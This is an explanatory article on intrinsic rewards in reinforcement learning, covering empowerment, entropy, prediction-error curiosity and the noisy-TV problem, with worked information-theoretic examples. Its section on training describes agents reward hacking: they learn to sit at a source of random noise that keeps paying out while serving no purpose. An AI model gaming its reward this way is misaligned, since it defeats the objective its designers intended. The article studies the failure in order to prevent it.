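# Rewarding agents for what they control: why rewards for change attach to environmental noise, and how to prevent it

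## Agents, intrinsic rewards and empowerment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns from a numerical reward. The reward is usually a task score, such as points in a game or distance walked. An intrinsic reward needs no task score and can be computed from the agent's own actions and observations alone. Some intrinsic rewards encourage an agent to influence its surroundings, or to stay where it can reach many different futures. The best-known of these is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005).

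An agent's surroundings also change by themselves. If a reward measures only how much the environment varies, wind in the trees or static on a screen can increase it as easily as anything the agent does. An agent maximising this reward can therefore spend its time on changes it did not cause.

### The loop of observing and acting

An agent and its environment interact in a loop, which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) models in discrete time steps. The agent reads its sensors and picks an action. The action affects the next state of the world, which affects the next sensor reading, and the agent chooses again. In the formulas that follow, s is the state from which the agent acts, A is its action or sequence of actions, and S' is the outcome, meaning the state or observation that comes after.

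Designers use intrinsic rewards mainly because task rewards are often rare. An agent that must make a long series of correct moves before it scores its first point has nothing to learn from until it makes them all by chance. *Did I do that?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) describes addressing this with a second, much more frequent reward, which leads the agent to new states and so makes it more likely to come across the task's own reward.

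Another, more ambitious reason to use intrinsic rewards is to get sensible behaviour from a machine that currently has no task. An animal that touches fire feels pain and moves away, without working out how the burn affects its chances of survival. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe pain as a proxy for survival. A designer who writes an intrinsic reward supplies a similar proxy, but Salge and colleagues note in their 2014 paper that a mechanism that helps on average may reliably produce harmful behaviour in particular circumstances.

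### Four measures of information

Empowerment builds on four quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. These quantities are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −∑ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calculates about 3.32 bits for ten equally likely results. The outcome entropy, H(S'|s), is the entropy of what follows from state s before the action is known.

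*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about one variable that is left once one knows another:

H(X|Y) = −∑ p(y) ∑ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

Suppose an agent sets a lamp's switch up or down at random. If the lamp works, knowing the switch's position leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about whether it is lit, but a full bit about the result of a fair coin toss next door. The uncertainty that remains about an outcome S' when we know the action A and the current state s is the conditional entropy, H(S'|A,s).

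*Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(A;S'|s) = H(S'|s) − H(S'|A,s)

Mutual information measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The switch and the lamp share 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the switch and the coin next door share 1 − 1 = 0 bits. We get the same number if we take the uncertainty about the action and subtract what remains after seeing the outcome.

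*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities achieves:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

If an agent always leaves the switch up, its actions share no information with the lamp because there is no uncertainty to remove, but the capacity of the switch is still 1 bit. If a loose contact makes the lamp show the wrong state one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits. In engineering, capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably.

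### The 2005 definition

Klyubin and colleagues wanted one measure of how favourable a situation is that would work for any creature or machine, whatever its body and goals. They had noticed a recurring pattern, which they summarised as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." High rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person take up more activities, and good Othello players value positions that leave them more legal moves.

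To turn the rule into a number, they treated the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. In the form that later work mostly uses, which fixes the starting state, it reads:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S'|s)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S' is the sensor reading after the last of them. If an agent has a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading, its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit of empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general case, in which perfect control over N equally likely, distinguishable states amounts to log₂ N bits.

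In the original experiments, an agent on an endless square grid can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits wherever it starts. Klyubin and colleagues then placed a box on the grid. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push, and whose position it can sense, raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now control the box's final position as well as its own. When they removed the pushable box's position from the sensor, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, because the agent could still push the box but could no longer perceive the result. Empowerment therefore counts only influence that the agent can sense. The same researchers kept this condition in *Keep Your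 Options Open* (2008).

The primer *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) restates the definition almost unchanged. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces its extensions, which concern time and feedback. In 2011 Capdepuy included feedback, so that observations along the way can shape later actions. Abel and colleagues, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), generalised the measure to arbitrary stretches of actions and observations. They paired it with plasticity, the opposite influence, from observations to actions, and proved that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment.

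### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment measures how much an agent could change in principle, which Klyubin and colleagues explicitly distinguish from how much it actually changes. An agent standing idle beside the pushable box has high empowerment even though it changes nothing. Pacing up and down a narrow corridor changes an agent's position at every step, but the agent has little empowerment there.

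The maximum in the formula produces this difference because it ranges over every possible way of choosing actions, including ways the agent will never adopt. Salge and colleagues stress that the action probabilities that achieve the capacity are in general not the ones the agent uses to act. An agent driven by empowerment computes the empowerment of each state, then moves to the state where it is highest. Belikov adds that an agent cannot, strictly speaking, optimise its empowerment in a given state, because empowerment depends only on the state, the available actions and the dynamics of the world. Training can instead raise the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour, which is never larger than empowerment, and the time the agent spends in states where empowerment is high.

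Letting the agent choose freely also gives the measure a causal meaning. Mutual information is symmetric, so a high value in recorded data does not show that the action produced the outcome, because a common cause may have produced both. The 2005 definition rules out a common cause by making the actions independent of the state of the world, as if an experimenter had set them.

But an agent rarely knows the true dynamics. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the capacity under the true transition probabilities objective empowerment, and the capacity under the agent's beliefs about them subjective empowerment. An empowerment reward that an agent computes from a learned model is subjective, so errors in the model affect the reward.

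### Three sources of change

Changes that follow an action can come from the agent, the environment, or both. Corcoll and colleagues illustrate all three with a bomb that is about to explode beside an agent. The environment causes the explosion, which will happen whatever the agent does. The agent causes the change in its own position. Any loss of health depends on both, because the explosion harms the agent if it moves left or stays still, but not if it moves right.

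Change is exogenous if it would happen in the same way whatever the agent did. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in the environment both natural variation, such as wind and gravity, and other agents that follow their own policies. Some exogenous change is regular, like the movement of a clock's hands, and adds nothing to the outcome entropy given the present state and the law of motion. Static does add to it, because knowing the present frame does not help predict the next one.

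The joint case is the least intuitive. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015) formalize it in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*. They divide the information that the current world state and the action together carry about the next world state into four parts: what only the action carries, what only the world state carries, what both carry redundantly, and what appears only when one knows both. Their standard example of the last part is the exclusive-or function, which also describes a push-button lamp, where a press turns the lamp off if it was on and on if it was off. To tell whether the lamp is now lit, one must know both whether the agent pressed the button and whether the lamp was lit before. This is why the formula for empowerment fixes the state s. If the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, button and lamp share 0 bits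 when the starting state is unknown and can share 1 bit when it is known.

Their division covers only what the present state and the action make predictable. Fresh randomness falls outside all four parts and into the remaining entropy, even though an agent may help cause it. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes a small system with a hidden binary state and two actions, one of which resets the state by tossing a fair coin while the other holds it fixed. If we leave out the original's sensor noise and let the agent see the state directly, an agent that always resets faces an outcome entropy of 1 bit, but its actions convey nothing about the outcome. An agent's actions convey the most information, about 0.32 bits, when it resets with probability 2/5. The agent causes the toss but does not control how the coin lands, so empowerment measures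 only the effect of choosing between tossing and holding.

Other agents can have a similar effect. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) simulated two disc-shaped agents moving across a plane and measured the empowerment of one of them over four steps. Where the two might collide, its empowerment was substantially lower when the other disc turned at random than when it moved predictably or stood still. The random turns added noise to the effects of the first agent's actions, so fewer of those effects could be told apart.

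### Noise in the definition and in its relatives

Randomness that is independent of an action's effects does not change empowerment. Suppose the sensor reports both the lamp and a coin that somebody else tosses at every step. If the agent sets the lamp's switch at random, the outcome entropy is 2 bits. Knowing the action removes the uncertainty about the lamp but not about the coin, so 1 bit remains. The mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the same as without the coin, and no other way of using the switch gives more. Replacing the coin with a noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable observations, raises both entropies by the same large amount, so their difference stays at 1 bit.

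Many rewards that share the name or spirit of empowerment lack this protection, partly because researchers first tried the idea in deterministic worlds such as the grid with the box, where each action has exactly one outcome. The remaining entropy is then zero, so mutual information equals outcome entropy. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment in such a world is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Counting reachable states, measuring the spread of outcomes and computing the capacity therefore all rank situations identically there. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) accordingly describes an empowered agent as one that heads for the state with the most reachable futures, *if the environment is deterministic*. The description fails without that condition, as the lamp and the coin show. They have four possible joint outcomes, or 2 bits' worth,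 and the agent controls 1 bit of them.

The amount of computation required is another part of the explanation. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes channel capacity as notoriously demanding to compute, and with five actions there are almost ten million sequences of ten steps. Practical systems therefore rely on approximations, some of which hold only under restrictive assumptions. For instance, the fast sampling method in the 2014 paper by Salge and colleagues is for deterministic worlds.

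Some related measures share empowerment's motive but compute a different quantity. In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a principle in physics that Salge and colleagues describe as "proto-empowerment", simpler and less specific than the original. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies a group of skill-discovery methods as empowerment, though they measure the information between a skill's label and the resulting path rather than between actions and outcomes. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) identifies two components of empowerment, control and variability. A designer can easily keep the variability and lose the control, which leaves a reward for change. In the room with the lamp and the coin, this reward is 2 bits, while empowerment is 1 bit. With the noisy TV switched on, almost all of the reward comes from static.

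## How a reward for change comes to pay for noise

An example with four imaginary rooms shows exactly how much of a reward for change comes from the agent's actions and how much comes from noise.

### The four rooms

Each room has two buttons. At every step the agent presses one of them, and over time it presses both equally often.

- In the lamp room, one button sets a lamp on and the other sets it off.
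- In the TV room, a screen shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at every step, whichever button the agent presses.
- The lamp-and-TV room contains both devices. The buttons set the lamp, and the screen changes by itself.
- In the remote room, one button brings up one of the 16 pictures at random, and the other leaves the screen blank.

Where all outcomes are equally likely, the outcome entropy is the logarithm of their number. The lamp room has two outcomes, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the TV room has 16, which gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The lamp-and-TV room has 2 × 16 = 32 combinations, or 5 bits. In the remote room the outcomes are unequal. The blank screen has probability 1/2, and each picture has probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. An outcome with probability p contributes p × log₂(1/p), so the total is:

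H(S'|s) = 1/2 × 1 + 16 × 1/32 × 5 = 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 bits

Knowing which button the agent pressed leaves a remaining entropy of 0 bits in the lamp room. In the TV room the button tells us nothing, so all 4 bits remain. In the lamp-and-TV room the button settles the lamp and leaves the 4 bits of the picture. In the remote room, half of the presses leave 4 bits and the other half leave none, which averages 2 bits. Subtracting gives the mutual information:

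| Room | Outcome entropy | Remaining entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TV | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lamp and TV | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Remote | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the reward is outcome entropy, an agent that can walk between the rooms gets the most reward in the lamp-and-TV room. If it can choose only between the lamp room and the TV room, it chooses the TV room, where the reward is four times as large even though the buttons do nothing. If the reward is remaining entropy, the agent gets the same reward in the TV room and the lamp-and-TV room, and none in the lamp room. If the reward is mutual information, it gets 1 bit in every room where the buttons make a difference and 0 bits in the TV room.

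The table assumes that the agent presses both buttons equally often, but a learning agent can change how often it presses each one. If it presses the picture button in the remote room with probability p, the remaining entropy is 4p bits. An agent rewarded for remaining entropy therefore always presses the picture button, which raises its reward from 2 bits to 4. An agent rewarded for outcome entropy does almost the same. Its reward is highest, at log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, when the blank screen and the 16 pictures are all equally likely, which happens when it presses the picture button 16 times out of 17.

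With either habit, the agent uses less of the control it has over the screen. When it presses for pictures 16 times in 17, the mutual information between button and screen falls from 1 bit to about 0.32, and when it always presses for pictures, it falls to zero. The agent's empowerment is still 1 bit, because it could use both buttons, but the reward for entropy has trained it to press the same one always or almost always.

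### Rewards that count any change

Empowerment measures both the variety of outcomes and the agent's control over them. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe this variety as the diversity of reachable states. Outcome entropy measures the variety but not the control. Several other rewards measure diversity or change in different units, and they also leave out control.

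To compare them, suppose that the screen has four pixels, each white (+1) or black (−1), which makes 2⁴ = 16 pictures. On a blank screen every pixel is 0. The lamp is +1 when lit and −1 when dark. With both buttons pressed equally often, the rewards are:

| Reward | Lamp | TV | Lamp and TV | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of state change (mean squared) | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Variance of reached states | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
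| Number of reachable states | 2 | 16 | 32 | 17 |
| Prediction error (mean squared, after learning) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The reward for size of state change is the squared distance between one state and the next. A pixel that is randomly set to −1 or +1 at every step changes half the time, and each change adds 4 to the squared distance, so each pixel adds 2 per step on average. This is the only reward in the table that is also positive for perfectly regular change, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

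The variance of reached states measures how far outcomes spread around their average. Some researchers use it as a proxy for empowerment in an assistant that helps a person. In the example, each flickering pixel adds as much variance as the lamp. Static on a screen of 10,000 independent pixels would therefore add 10,000 times as much variance as the lamp, even though a person might consider the lamp the only thing in the room worth controlling.

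The idea of counting reachable states goes back to a maxim by the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, which Salge and colleagues quote: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." Counting states follows this maxim in a deterministic world, but in the TV room the agent can't choose which of the 16 reachable states occurs. A count also ignores probabilities. If the TV showed one picture 99 percent of the time and the other 15 shared the remaining 1 percent equally, the count would still be 16, although the outcome entropy would drop to about 0.12 bits.

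Outcome entropy accounts for probabilities, but it measures only the variety of outcomes available from the present state. Belikov points out that an agent can score highly while staying in a small area if it can switch among many states there. A high reward therefore doesn't prove that the agent is exploring, even in an environment without noise.

Prediction error is the least obvious reward on the list because it takes the agent's action into account. The agent trains a model to predict the next observation from the present observation and the action, and its reward is the size of the model's error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as −log p(x'|x,a), where x and x' are descriptions of the present and next observations and a is the action. In practice they used the squared difference between the predicted and actual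 x'.

Even a perfect model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, which is the entropy that mutual information subtracts. Such a model predicts the lamp without error, but its best guess for a pixel that is randomly +1 or −1 is 0, so its squared error stays at 1 per pixel however long it trains. Including the action in the calculation therefore doesn't stop the agent from being rewarded for noise if the reward is the part that the action doesn't explain.

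The noise need not be truly random. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or an incomplete view of the world can also make events unpredictable to the agent, with the same effect on its reward. A screen playing a fixed but very complicated film could keep an agent watching if its model was too small to learn the film.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a reward of this kind as a principle of physics. In thermodynamics, an entropic force pushes a system towards conditions that it can realise in more ways. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the idea to entire future paths instead of momentary arrangements. Their causal path entropy, for a system that starts at x₀ and runs for a time τ, is:

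S(x₀,τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path|x₀) ln Pr(path|x₀)

The integral runs over all paths the system might take, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. The force is the gradient of S multiplied by a "causal path temperature" that sets its strength. It pushes the system towards states with more varied possible futures.

In simulations, the force moved a particle to the centre of its box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. A disc too large to enter a tube used a smaller disc to free a third one inside. Two discs in separate compartments pulled the ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that such forces might be the basis of a general, potentially universal model of adaptive behaviour.

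Wissner-Gross and Freer's path entropy counts environmental randomness. Its formula contains no action. They calculate a path's probability by summing over everything the environment might do, and they never subtract the variety that the environment caused. They also state that the force they derive from this entropy vanishes if the system and its environment are both deterministic. Empowerment, by contrast, can be high in a deterministic world. For example, the agent on the 2005 deterministic grid had almost 6 bits of it.

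In the simulations, the randomness comes from a heat bath that gives the objects small random kicks. Only randomness that affects the system's path counts, so a TV that is outside the system and never affects it adds no path entropy. But Wissner-Gross and Freer measure diversity over every part of the system, including parts that the force cannot push. If the system includes the screen in the TV room, the path entropy over one step is 4 bits, all of it from noise.

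The formula can still give sensible results because the random kicks stand in for choices. Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the force as an average of short-term directions, weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths each direction makes reachable. The kicks are a fair sample of the agent's options if it can push itself wherever the heat bath might kick it, but not if the environment can do things the agent cannot, such as change the picture.

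Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula does not explain the published demonstrations. When each step depends only on the present state, the path entropy is the sum of the entropies of the noise at each step. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, as it is in the demonstrations, this sum is the same from every starting point, so its gradient is zero and there is no force.

Wissner-Gross and Freer rely on the walls of the box to make some starting points better than others. Kappen replied that objects bounce off these walls elastically, which mirrors their paths without changing the entropy. He conceded that variables hidden from the calculation might explain the tool and string examples, but not the particle or pole examples.

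Kappen's formula also covers noise that varies from place to place. For Gaussian noise in one dimension, doubling the typical size of the kicks adds exactly 1 bit of entropy per step. Other things being equal, the force therefore points towards the place with the stronger kicks, much as a reward for outcome entropy leads an agent to the TV room.

Later work has kept the idea and sometimes simplified it. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) models choices in groups by treating all available future paths as equally probable, so the entropy depends only on the number of paths. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes causal path entropy as a measure of the "diversity of future options available to an agent." But paths are options only if the agent can choose between them. In the TV room, there are 16 possible paths over one step, and the agent cannot control which one it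 takes.

A reward does not have to count noise for an agent to swing a pole upright. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a "kicked" variant of empowerment, in which the agent chooses a single action at the start of the path and the calculation discards later variation that the agent does not control. In a test on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, the agent swung the pendulum upright in about 10 seconds, compared with about 13 for ordinary empowerment, and kept it there.

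### The noisy TV, from 1991 to 2018

Researchers have known about the problem with prediction error for almost as long as they have used it as a reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the reward and the problem to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The original version of artificial curiosity used prediction errors directly as rewards, which soon caused trouble in random environments. Schmidhuber's first remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time. Salge and colleagues accordingly describe the ideal world for Schmidhuber's curious agent as one with novelty it can learn, which excludes true randomness.

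The problem remained mostly a thought experiment until Burda and colleagues built an environment that produced it. Their main study trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They tested several ways of describing the screen to the prediction model, but mostly used two. One was a fixed neural network with random weights. The other used features learned by an inverse model, a network that guesses the action from the states before and after it.

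Agents using the inverse model's description outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games, and those using the random network did so in 70 percent, although neither was rewarded for points. Burda and colleagues saw no agent get stuck on noise in these games, so testing on them alone would have missed the fault. They therefore designed an environment to expose it.

In a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, an agent started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent never found the goal with this reward alone, but when a curiosity reward was added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

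Burda and colleagues then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This is essentially the remote room, where the agent chooses when to produce noise but not which picture appears. The researchers expected the TV to be an "irresistible attraction", and it drastically slowed learning with both descriptions of the screen. Some agents still reached the goal consistently after long enough training. Burda and colleagues reported learning curves, each normally an average of three runs, but no overall number for the slowdown.

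The experiment shows that the failure can happen in a working system, but not how common it is elsewhere, because it used only one purpose-built maze. The agents had an incentive to leave the TV and recover, since they earned a reward for reaching the goal as well as for curiosity. The theoretical argument that a pure prediction-error agent should never leave the screen therefore did not fully apply to them.

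The remote control made the test harder for the inverse model in particular. A screen that changes by itself doesn't help the model guess the agent's action, so the model can leave it out of its description. But when an action changes the channel, the new picture is evidence that the agent took that action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* identifies this as a weakness of the approach, because the description can filter out noise that is independent of the agent and still include noise that the agent triggers.

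### Why training makes the error worse

Noise can make up only a small part of the reward when an agent acts at random. Suppose a building has 99 lamp rooms, each with an outcome entropy of 1 bit, and one TV room with 4 bits. An agent that wanders evenly among them, pressing buttons at random, averages (99 × 1 + 4)/100 = 1.03 bits per step, and less than 4 percent of that comes from noise. A designer who checked the reward on this agent's records would find it almost entirely accurate and might consider the noise tolerable.

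Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than the alternatives. A step in the TV room earns 4 bits instead of 1, so the trained agent goes there and stays, and all of its reward then comes from noise. The reward formula hasn't changed, but the agent has found the one place where it gives too much reward. The better an agent is at maximising reward, the more reliably it will find such places.

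The same thing happens within the remote room. If the reward for an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), an agent that presses both buttons equally often earns 5 bits for a picture and 1 bit for a blank screen, so it learns to press for pictures more often. The reward for a blank screen rises as blank screens become rarer, but the two rewards do not become equal until the agent presses for pictures 16 times in 17.

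Rewarding prediction error adds a further problem, because the model learns at the same time as the agent. At the start, when the model predicts 0 for everything, the reward in the lamp-and-TV room is 5 units of squared error, 1 from the lamp and 4 from the screen. As the model learns how the buttons work, the lamp's contribution falls to zero, while the screen's stays at 4. Learning therefore removes the reward for everything predictable and leaves only the reward for noise.

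*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the result as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Designers use prediction error to estimate how much an agent could still learn from an observation, assuming the error will fall as the agent sees the observation again. Random pictures teach the agent nothing useful, but they produce the highest prediction error available and that error never falls, so training encourages the agent to keep watching them.

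The problem persisted after the 2018 demonstration. Belikov (2026) still lists getting stuck at a source of noise as a failure of agents driven by prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding improvement in prediction rather than prediction error, and calls robust exploration in the presence of noisy TVs an open problem.

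## Conditioning the reward on the agent's actions

Mutual information subtracts the part of the outcome that the agent's action does not explain. This removes any reward for static that is independent of both the agent's actions and the things those actions change.

### The forward form

The forward form of mutual information consists of two uncertainties about the outcome, which an agent computes by predicting forwards from its action:

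I(A;S'|s) = H(S'|s) − H(S'|A,s)

The first term pays for variety, and the second deducts the variety that the action does not explain.

The difference is zero both when the buttons are disconnected and nothing ever changes (0 − 0) and in the TV room (4 − 4). Salge and colleagues relate this to the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness, that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have either no outcomes or random ones.

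The subtraction also works one step at a time. An agent that takes action a and reaches outcome s' can receive the reward

r = log₂ [ p(s'|a,s) / p(s'|s) ]

where p(s'|s) is the probability of the outcome averaged over all the actions the agent might have taken. The average of r is the mutual information. In the TV room, every picture has probability 1/16 whether or not one knows the button, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0 for every picture. In the lamp-and-TV room, a particular lamp setting together with a particular picture has probability 1/16 given the right button and 1/32 otherwise, so every step earns exactly 1 bit. A rare picture therefore brings no lucky windfall, as it would under a reward for surprise.

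An agent usually has to learn both probabilities. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) trains one model that includes the action and another that leaves it out, and warns that model errors may lead the agent to prefer states where its intervention increases uncertainty. The model without the action is often harder to get right. Belikov points out that a model that predicts a single bell curve will centre it between the possible outcomes. If a lamp's value is either +1 or −1, the model predicts 0, a value the lamp never has.

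Mutual information also has an upper bound that outcome entropy lacks. Observing the outcome can at most remove all uncertainty about the action, so I(A;S'|s) is at most H(A|s), which is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. An agent that chooses between two buttons can therefore earn at most 1 bit per step, however many pixels the screen beside it has.

### Why independent noise earns nothing

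The lamp and the TV are an instance of a general result. Split the outcome into two parts, S' = (X',E'), where X' depends on the action and E' is noise. Suppose that for every action a,

p(x',e'|a,s) = p(x'|a,s) × p(e'|s)

In words, the noise has the same probabilities whatever the agent does and whatever happens to X'. Then

I(A;X',E'|s) = I(A;X'|s)

The proof uses the fact that the entropies of independent variables add up. Before one knows the action, the total uncertainty is

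H(X',E'|s) = H(X'|s) + H(E'|s)

Knowing the action may reduce the first part, but it tells us nothing about the noise:

H(X',E'|A,s) = H(X'|A,s) + H(E'|s)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels H(E'|s) and leaves H(X'|s) − H(X'|A,s), which is I(A;X'|s).

The assumption is about how the world works, so the result holds for any way of choosing actions, including the one that achieves the maximum, and empowerment is therefore unchanged. Each reward r is also unchanged, because p(e'|s) cancels in the ratio.

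The noise must be independent of the action and X' *together*, not just of each separately. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons, which sets off a hidden coin toss. One lamp shows the coin, and a second lamp shows the coin if the agent pressed the left button and its opposite if the agent pressed the right. Each lamp alone is independent of the button, and the two lamps are independent of each other. But the lamps match only if the agent pressed left, so together they carry 1 bit about the action. Deleting the second lamp from the sensor as noise would remove all the agent's measurable control. The assumption also fails if the agent watches the noise and copies it into its actions.

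The proof fails, too, when the noise affects X'. In that case we need the more general chain rule for mutual information:

I(A;X',E'|s) = I(A;X'|s) + I(A;E'|X',s)

The last term is never negative, and it is positive when seeing the noise helps to explain what happened to X'. The lamp with the loose contact carries about 0.53 bits of information about its switch. If the sensor also reports whether the contact slipped, an observer can correct for the slips and always recover the switch's position. The information then rises to 1 bit, although the agent controls the lamp no better than before. Measuring a disturbance that interacts with the action can therefore raise the reward, but never above H(A|s).

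### A dial that sometimes slips

Agents only partly control most real devices. For example, suppose an agent chooses each of a dial's four settings equally often. The dial lands on the chosen setting 90 percent of the time, and on each of the other three with probability 1/30.

All four settings are equally common overall, so the outcome entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once one knows which setting the agent chose, the remaining entropy is

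H(S'|A,s) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 3 × 1/30 × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits

The mutual information is 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits. Because the dial works the same way at every setting, no other way of choosing settings gives more mutual information, so 1.37 bits is also the capacity.

A perfect on-off switch earns 1 bit, and a perfect four-setting dial earns 2. The unreliable dial comes out ahead of the perfect switch because its extra settings add more variety than its slips take away. How long that lasts depends on how often it obeys:

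| How often the dial obeys | Remaining entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| 81% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 0% | 1.58 | 0.42 |

A dial that moves to the chosen position about 81 percent of the time gives the same reward as the switch. At 25 percent, it is equally likely to land on any position and gives no reward. A dial that never moves to the chosen position (the bottom row) gives more reward than one that does so 25 percent of the time, because its position rules out one of the four choices, and an agent that knew this could use it. Mutual information measures how much actions affect the outcome, so a switch wired backwards gives the same reward as one wired correctly.

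A single turn of the 90 percent dial gives a reward of log₂(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.85 bits when the dial turns as directed and log₂((1/30)/0.25) ≈ −2.91 bits when it slips. A single reward can therefore be negative, but the average reward under the true probabilities never is.

### Why empowerment uses the best action probabilities

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Assuming that every action is equally likely can understate the agent's control, although it is the simplest choice and independent noise still cancels.

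*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them lead to the same state, and the last leads to a different one. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms), even though the agent can choose between two outcomes. If it takes the unusual action half the time, the mutual information rises to log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the capacity.

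The distortion gets worse as the agent looks further ahead, because the number of action sequences grows and many of them may end in the same place. Jung and colleagues computed both measures for a world with two actions and three states, of which state 3 is a trap that no action leads out of. Converted from logarithms into an effective number of distinguishable outcomes, their results were:

| Steps ahead | State 1, equal probabilities | State 1, capacity | State 2, equal probabilities | State 2, capacity |
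|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.17 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 2.10 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.05 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 2 |

From state 2 the agent always has two options, to fall into the trap or to stay out of it, so capacity gives the value 2 at every horizon. If all action sequences are equally likely, the value drops towards 1, which means no choice, as the horizon grows, because most sequences end in the trap. This is already true of most of the 32 five-step sequences.

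Capacity is calculated as if the agent knew which actions matter. An agent that pressed its 100 buttons at random would find the unusual one once in a hundred tries on average, and its behaviour would convey little. Jung and colleagues see no better choice than capacity for judging how good a *state* is. They have not yet specified how the agent behaves, so they have no natural set of action probabilities to use, and equal probabilities miss distinctions that the best ones reveal.

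### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Finding the best probabilities takes a search. The standard method for a finite list of actions is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972. Given the transition probabilities p(s'|a,s), it works as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Compute the average outcome probabilities, p(s'|s) = ∑ p(a) p(s'|a,s).
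3. For each action, compute d(a) = ∑ p(s'|a,s) log₂ [p(s'|a,s)/p(s'|s)]. This number is large if the action leads to outcomes that are otherwise unusual.
4. Take the average of d(a), weighted by the current action probabilities. This is the current mutual information.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the mutual information hardly changes.

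In the 100-action example, a single update reaches the final probabilities. The unusual outcome has probability 1/100 at first, so the update multiplies the unusual action's probability by 100. The common outcome has probability 99/100, so the update multiplies the probability of each other action by only 100/99. After rescaling, the unusual action has probability 1/2 and the other 99 share the rest.

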